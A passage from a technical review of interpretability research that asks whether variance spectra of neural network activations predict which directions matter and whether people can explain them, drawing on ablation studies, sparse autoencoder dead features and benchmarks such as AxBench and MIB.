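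where "loss with zeros" is the prediction loss after setting those activations to zero. These are the shares of the 4,096 directions needed to recover over 99%:

| Activations | Share of directions | Number of directions |
|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 39.1% | about 1,600 |
| Feed-forward outputs | 95.3% | about 3,900 |
| Residual stream | 96.9% | about 3,970 |

The three percentages aren't exactly comparable, because setting activations to zero does different amounts of damage in each case. If zeroing the residual stream raised the loss from 2 to 12, a 99% recovery would still leave it 0.1 too high. If zeroing one layer's attention output raised the loss only to 2.1, the same recovery would leave it 0.001 too high. The standard is probably stricter for attention outputs, which makes their low figure more impressive. The high figure for the residual stream could mean either that nearly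 every direction matters a little or that a few important ones come late in the ranking, since the count depends on the order.

Salfati ran a similar test on GPT-2, an older model with 768 coordinates per layer, by projecting the activations in blocks 3 to 8 onto their leading principal directions. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

| Directions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity | Increase in loss |
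|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 | 4.29 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 | 2.41 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 | 1.13 |
| 768 | 100% | 47 | 0 |

Discarding a thousandth of the variance tripled the perplexity. This is strong evidence against using the share of variance to measure how much of the model's function survives, but Salfati's explanation doesn't work. Salfati found that the model was about equally sensitive to small random changes along all 768 directions, and concluded that importance must be spread broadly. But equal sensitivities would make importance proportional to variance, so the first eight directions should have accounted for about 95% of the importance.

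Massive activations are a likely reason for the mismatch, since they can dominate the leading directions while perplexity depends mostly on ordinary tokens. The GPT-2 result may therefore reflect the failure to deal with outliers before measuring variance more than it reflects a general property of directions. But Wang and colleagues excluded extreme tokens and still needed almost all the directions of the residual stream.

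Salfati also looked for the directions in the middle of Mistral 7B that best predict the output of its last block. The top 128 of these shared only 4% of their span with the top 128 principal directions. Two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would overlap by about 128/4,096, or 3%, so the two sets were almost unrelated. But the predictive directions had an R² only 23% higher than the principal directions. If that is a relative difference, the principal directions' R² was still about four-fifths as high, perhaps because many directions contain the same information.

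An informal experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model shows that the largest singular values can be a misleading guide to how many directions matter. The vectors that the layers added to the residual stream while the model wrote a short text had two singular values far larger than the rest. Yet across four prompts, the truncated model needed between 1,886 and 3,329 leading directions, out of 4,096, to give the same text at least its original probability.

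The author later reported that a coding error had left the outputs of the feed-forward layers out of the decomposition, which included only those of the attention layers, so the counts are rough. The smallest count is also less impressive than it looks, because that text provided only 2,272 vectors and so at most 2,272 directions. Even so, two dominant directions were clearly far too few to reproduce a single paragraph. When the model wrote new text using only the 1,886 directions, it produced broken sentences.

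### States the network never meets

All these tests share a weakness. Deleting a direction removes information, but it also sets the coordinate along that direction to a fixed value, which may give the network an input unlike any it received in training. Suppose the toy layer has a mean of (0, 10), so its second coordinates are 10, 10, 11 and 9. Setting them all to the mean moves each point by at most 1, but setting them to zero moves each point by at least 9. Any damage from setting them to zero may therefore come from losing the mean, which contained no information about the inputs.

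Replacing a coordinate with its mean can also create an unnatural state. If the activations lie on a circle, replacing both coordinates with their means puts every input at the centre, where no real activation lies. Copying a coordinate from another real input doesn't always prevent this. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, consider activations that fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, 1.41r from the centre. They also tested three common methods of editing activations in real networks, and all three produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones.

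Some of these departures are harmless. If the next weight matrix W maps a change v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, so the change has no effect on that step. Others can activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use. The output may then be wrong for reasons unrelated to the deleted information, or look right even though the usual mechanism didn't produce it. Similarly, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) separates the effect of deleting information from the effect of "spoofing", in which the replacement value passes incorrect information to later layers.

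Normalisation creates a further problem in transformers, because after a large component of a vector is deleted, normalising the vector magnifies the rest. If a vector is (100, 1), rescaling it to length 1 makes its second coordinate about 0.01. If the first coordinate is deleted before rescaling, the second is 1, a hundred times as large. In the informal Llama experiment, keeping between roughly 300 and 1,500 directions made the layers' outputs grow enormously. The author suspected that the truncation had disabled whatever normally limits their size.

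For this reason, a deletion that does no harm is usually easier to interpret than one that does. The SciQ models worked almost perfectly without their top 50 directions, so any unnatural states this created evidently didn't matter for the task. Keeping only the top 10 directions removes all the others, and the resulting failure could come from missing information, an unnatural state or both. OLMo-2-7B scored 0.155 in that test, well below the 0.25 expected from guessing. A model that had only lost the relevant information should guess, so the truncation probably also pushed it towards wrong answers.

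### Where variance is a fair guide

The formula at the start of this section also shows when variance can be trusted. Suppose the next step multiplies the activations by a matrix W whose largest singular value is s, and we replace the coordinates after the first k principal directions with their means. The average squared change in the output is

Σ_{i>k} λᵢ‖Wvᵢ‖² ≤ s² Σ_{i>k} λᵢ

If W amplifies all directions about equally, the discarded variance is a good measure of the damage. It becomes misleading when W amplifies some low-variance directions far more than the high-variance ones. A direction with no variance across the sample can't explain any difference in how the network processes those inputs, although it may matter for other inputs.

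That restriction to the sample matters in practice. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to match brackets of 20 types. They simplified the attention layer that finds the matching bracket by projecting its keys and queries, the vectors that determine where it attends, onto their top singular directions. Four directions were enough to reproduce almost all the model's predictions on familiar bracket structures. On new structures, the original model remained nearly perfect but the simplified one often disagreed with it, because the leading directions missed something the model needed for unusual cases. In models trained to complete computer code, the gap was larger for predictions that required precise rules than for those where many nearby clues helped.

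The choice of inputs can also change a feature's rank in the spectrum. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports the share of variance along a direction trained to separate true from false statements. Across its eight tasks, the share ranged from 0.49% to 29.3% in the same layer. In two tasks, it was larger than the share along any perpendicular direction, so PCA would probably have found a direction close to the trained one. In the task with the lowest share, another direction had 57 times as much variance. This supports the earlier suggestion that PCA works best on narrow sets of inputs, such as those of the nuclear network.

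Disrupting high-variance directions can also affect a model's output differently from disrupting lower-variance ones. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) studied 18 language models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. It set aside the direction that the output layer uses to score the predicted token, then divided the rest of the residual stream by variance. Disrupting the highest-variance directions, at most 12 of them, changed the output immediately and often changed how the model interpreted the task. Disrupting the next group changed the output only several tokens later and left the interpretation intact. The models also depended on the low-variance directions at every step, but there are thousands of those, so the result doesn't show that any single one matters as much as a high-variance one.

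Guda also found that the direction for the predicted token was nearly perpendicular to the leading principal directions, and suggests that this separation serves to protect the prediction from most of the variation in the activations. But much of it could be chance, because two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.016. The finding still shows that someone looking only at the leading principal directions would miss the direction most directly tied to the model's next word.

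Variance also affects what later systems learn from a representation. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of their networks, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. Variance is thus a reasonable guide to what a new readout will learn first, even though the original network used both features equally.

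Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full description of the network's behavior to find what PCA misses by ranking directions by variance. Testing only the directions that PCA finds can confirm that they matter, but can't reveal that others are missing. In the network with two features, someone who kept two principal components and checked only the easy output would conclude that they had explained the layer. Checking both outputs would show that half of the network's behavior was still unexplained.

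## Whether spectra predict direct measures of interpretability

Deleting a direction shows whether a network depends on it, but a network can depend on a direction that nobody can describe. To test whether spectra predict interpretability, researchers need to score interpretability directly, and few studies report both a spectrum and such a score.

### How researchers score interpretability

The most common method asks a language model to explain when a unit is active, then grades the explanation by how well it predicts the unit's activity on new text. The unit can be a neuron, a principal direction or a dictionary feature, since each gives one number per token. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a typical version:

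1. Run the network on 64-token fragments of web text, record the unit's activation at every token, and rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest activations, show five of them to GPT-4 with the activations marked, and ask when the unit is active.
3. Give the explanation to GPT-3.5, which predicts the activations on ten other fragments, five that activate the unit strongly and five random ones.
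4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the activations, so high variance alone doesn't raise a unit's score. If a high-variance unit scores better, its activity must be easier to explain.

The choice of fragments affects the result. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) uses a related test of how well a judge can tell one unit's activating examples from those of other units. It compares neurons in Gemma 3 4B with the features of a transcoder, a sparse approximation of a feed-forward layer. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from their strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range. A neuron can therefore have a clear meaning when it activates most strongly and a mixture of meanings at lower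 activations.

Automated scores are also only substitutes for human judgment. Klindt and colleagues checked their image-similarity measure against an experiment in which people guessed which of two images would activate a neuron. They measured agreement by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so chance is 0.5. Agreement was highest in the network's early layers, where it reached only 0.71.

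Other tests do not use the explanation and instead measure whether a direction can detect a concept, steer a model's output towards it, or change one specific step in a computation.

### The GPT-2 XL test

Marshall and Kirchner compared spectra with explanation scores in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 48 layers. They had argued that random projections of a layer are easier to read when its spectrum is concentrated. The power-law exponent α, again fitted to components 10 to 50, stayed below 1 throughout the network, so their theory predicted that random projections would be rough and hard to read in every layer.

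Marshall and Kirchner took explanation scores for single neurons from an earlier study and computed new ones for random projections. The neurons' scores were fairly high in the first layers, fell until about two-thirds of the way through the model, and then rose again. Random projections showed the opposite pattern and scored highest where neurons scored lowest. They suggest that the two methods could complement each other.

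Each layer has one spectrum but two interpretability scores, one for its neurons and one for its projections, and these scores move in opposite directions with depth. A spectral statistic that increased with the neurons' scores would therefore decrease with the projections' scores, which makes it hard to claim that spectra predict interpretability in general. Marshall and Kirchner also describe how the exponent and the scores change with depth but don't report a correlation between them.

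Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret. The test covers one model, and neighbouring layers tend to be similar, so 48 layers provide far fewer than 48 independent comparisons. Many other things change with depth, including what the layers represent and how close they are to the output. The two sets of scores also came from different simulators. The earlier study used GPT-4 to predict the neurons' activations, while Marshall and Kirchner used an older model for the projections.

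The spectrum can also distort the projection scores directly. For two projections with independent random weights, the average squared correlation is roughly

Σλᵢ² / (Σλᵢ)² = 1/PR

where PR is the participation ratio. With a participation ratio of 34, the typical correlation is below 0.2, so each projection is largely a new test. If one direction holds nearly all the variance, every projection is almost a copy of it, apart from sign and scale. The average score then says whether that one direction is easy to explain, however many projections the researcher tries.

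Most importantly, Marshall and Kirchner did not change GPT-2 XL's spectrum. They varied dropout in their image networks but did not compute explanation scores for those networks. A stronger test would be to train many versions of one model with different spectra and score the same kind of unit at the same depth in each. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses a similar design with 30 sparse autoencoders in each of three language models. For every pair, it checks whether the autoencoder with the higher interpretability score also steers the model better. The same pairwise comparison would work for spectra.

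Comparing directions within a single layer avoids the problem of depth. *From What to How* (2025) scored the components of a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by the clarity of the images that activate them. Components that had stronger peak activations or were active more often tended to be clearer. Both properties usually increase variance, so this is some evidence that high-variance directions are easier to interpret. But these directions came from a sparse autoencoder, and principal directions with high variance may still be mixtures.

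### Effective rank and dead features

Wang and colleagues found a much clearer relationship between spectra and "dead" features, which are a problem in training sparse autoencoders. They call a feature dead if it never becomes active over 10 million tokens. Many features in a large dictionary are dead, and they waste memory and computation without explaining anything.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the effective rank was about 90% of the 4,096 dimensions for the residual stream and similar for feed-forward outputs, but only about 60% for attention outputs. The rank of attention outputs was low largely because the weight matrix that combines the heads' outputs further shrinks the weakest directions.

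Wang and colleagues call this pattern universal, but their additional results include exceptions. In Qwen3-4B, the effective rank was 990 for the residual stream and 1,122 for attention outputs. The residual stream also had the lower rank in Qwen3-8B when the model processed code.

The table gives the share of dead features in 32,768-feature dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B. The last three columns differ in how many features the autoencoder uses for each token.

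| Activations | Effective rank | 32 per token | 64 per token | 128 per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 7 | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| Attention, layer 15 | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
| Attention, layer 23 | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| Residual stream, layer 15 | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| Residual stream, layer 23 | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Residual stream, layer 7 | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

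Attention outputs have a lower rank and far more dead features in every column. Within each type of activation, rank and the number of dead features are less closely related. For example, with 128 features per token, layer 15 has fewer dead attention features than layer 23, despite having a lower rank.

A likely reason is that the autoencoder's features start training in random directions. On average, a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has only 768/4,096, or 19%, of its squared length within the top 768 principal directions. The autoencoder keeps only the features that respond most strongly to each token, and training updates only those. A feature that starts mostly along low-variance directions may never respond strongly enough to be updated. Wang and colleagues consider this kind of mismatch a key factor but leave the exact cause open.

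The proposed remedy is to project the initial feature directions onto the top 768 principal directions, called the active subspace. With 50 features per token, this reduced the number of dead features from about 16,100 to 4. Using a random subspace instead made training worse, so the choice of directions matters.

In a dictionary of about a million features, the new starting point alone still left many features dead. Wang and colleagues therefore added SparseAdam, an optimizer that updates a feature only when it is active. The combination cut dead features from 87% to below 1%. The optimizer contributed to that drop, so the spectrum explains only part of it. The new starting point helped little on the residual stream, or when training began with many active features per token and gradually reduced the number.

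The surviving features were no easier to understand. In a blinded comparison, Wang and colleagues rated 50 features from each method on a scale from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern without exceptions). The average was 3.52 with the ordinary starting point and 3.54 with the new one. The new starting point produced about twice as many working features, so it probably gives more interpretable features in total.

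The result therefore concerns the autoencoder more than the representation. A dead feature is an unused entry in the autoencoder's dictionary, and the presence or absence of such entries doesn't measure whether a person could understand the layer. In the table, the share of dead features for attention outputs at layer 15 falls from 79.9% to 25.6% when the autoencoder may use more features per token, although the layer's activations and spectrum stay the same. Knowing the spectrum helps a researcher choose a good starting point for the autoencoder's settings.

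### When one direction dominates the dictionary

A dominant direction causes a different problem. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders on the middle layers of ten language models, repeating the training with different random seeds. Massive activations caused the first principal direction to hold between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

They ranked features by how much worse the model's predictions became without them, then checked whether the 50 most important ones reappeared in another run. Fewer reappeared in models where the first direction had a larger share of the variance, with a correlation of −0.93 across the ten models. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

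A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the autoencoder has to reconstruct the vector (1, 0). It can use one feature along (1, 0) with strength 1, or two tilted features, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with strength 0.83, whose second coordinates cancel. Both reconstructions are exact, and if the training objective limits only the number of active features, it doesn't favor the single feature when the limit leaves room for two. Different runs therefore learn different tilted sets. Deleting one feature from a set also breaks the cancellation, which makes that feature look very important.

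The strengths add up to 1 for the single feature and 1.67 for the pair, so a penalty on total strength favours the single feature. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty in GPT-2, the share of top features that reappeared rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. They also removed the first principal direction before training and added it back afterwards, which raised the share in the affected models from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

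Here the spectrum is a useful warning sign, and the interventions support the explanation. Someone who interprets only the most important features of such a dictionary may be explaining ones that arose by chance in one training run. But a feature that reappears in every run can still be hard to explain. In SAEBench, a 2025 benchmark that Delisle and Tan cite, Karvonen and colleagues found that more accurate reconstruction at the same sparsity does not reliably improve concept detection or automated explanation scores.

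The dominant direction also inflates measures of reconstruction quality. If that direction accounts for a share p₁ of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained fraction of the variance in the other directions is about 1/(1 − p₁) times the reported fraction. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first direction unexplained.

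Delisle and Tan also cite a 2025 study by Saraswatula and Klindt that flattened the spectrum completely. Before training the autoencoder, it used PCA whitening, which rescales every principal direction to the same variance. The resulting features identified concepts better, but the reconstruction was worse. An earlier section showed that this rescaling preserves every linearly readable feature, so the improvement must come from how the autoencoder responds to the spectrum.

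### Detecting and steering concepts

In 2023, comparisons between PCA and other methods, such as the one by Klindt and colleagues, often used small networks or a single type of score. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) introduced a larger test on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer, they chose 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and had a language model write texts with and without each one.

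For detection, every method provides a direction, and the projection of a text's activations onto it should show whether the concept is present. For steering, the researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model answers a question. A language model then gives the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low rating on any one of them lowers it sharply. The table gives averages over the four layers.

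| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the means with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier trained on labelled texts | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal direction | 0.652 | 0.105 |
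| Prompting the model | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The first principal direction detected concepts better than chance, but it did worse than both versions of the sparse autoencoder at detection and steering. The supervised classifier was excellent at detection but slightly worse than PCA at steering, so a direction that detects a concept well can be nearly useless for steering.

This is a narrow test of PCA. Wu and colleagues computed the first principal direction from activations on texts that contain the concept, after subtracting the mean activation. Because all these texts share the concept, subtracting the mean removes much of what they have in common, and the first direction shows how they differ. Including texts without the concept made no significant difference, probably because the concept adds less variance than other sources, such as topic and style. Later principal directions might have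 detected some concepts well, but the benchmark didn't test them.

The low ranking of sparse autoencoders is also in dispute. Their detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when Wu and colleagues used labelled texts to choose the feature, so inaccurate feature descriptions account for much of the gap. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues from tests with Stack Exchange text that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines at steering.

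### Finding the variables in a computation

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a set of directions represents a specific variable in a model's reasoning. Suppose the model is adding 17 and 25, which requires carrying a 1. The researchers replace the values along the directions that supposedly represent the carried digit with those from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If they have found the right directions, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

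The researchers used labelled examples to learn which neurons, principal directions or autoencoder features to swap. They compared these methods with distributed alignment search, which uses labels to learn the directions themselves. The table gives average scores across the layers of Gemma-2-2B for three variables: the answer to a science question, the position of that answer among four options, and the continent of a city.

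| Units swapped | Answer | Position of the answer | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions learned with labels | 88 | 76 | 75 |
| Neurons | 82 | 63 | 66 |
| Principal directions | 78 | 64 | 63 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 70 | 54 | 64 |
| The whole activation vector | 63 | 43 | 48 |

In Mueller and colleagues' tests, principal directions did about as well as neurons (individual coordinates of the activation vector) and sometimes better than autoencoder features. This is a fairer test of PCA than *AxBench* because the researchers could select any principal direction, however little variance it explained.

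It also gives an empirical example of the rotation argument. Neurons, principal directions and the directions learned with labels are three sets of perpendicular axes in the same layer, with the same singular values, but the score for the continent ranges from 63 to 75 depending on which set is used.

PCA did much worse on simple questions about the color of an object. For the answer variable in Gemma-2-2B, it scored 57, compared with 84 for neurons and 73 for autoencoder features. Mueller and colleagues suspect that the roughly 100 training examples were too few to estimate the principal directions well. If each example contributes one vector, PCA can find at most about 100 directions in a layer with 2,304 coordinates. The neuron axes don't have to be estimated, and the autoencoders had already been trained on far more text.

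Later methods did better by not assuming that one set of straight directions fits all inputs. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods substantially improved results in a 2025 competition based on the benchmark. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the activations into regions and describes the local geometry of each. On the color questions, it scored up to 15 points higher than sparse autoencoders, and in Gemma it also beat PCA.

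These results fit the criticism in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that PCA describes variance across all inputs, while much of the information that interests researchers depends on context. The spectrum of a well-chosen region could therefore be more informative than that of the whole layer, but researchers would still have to test whether the shape of that spectrum predicts how well people can explain the directions in the region.
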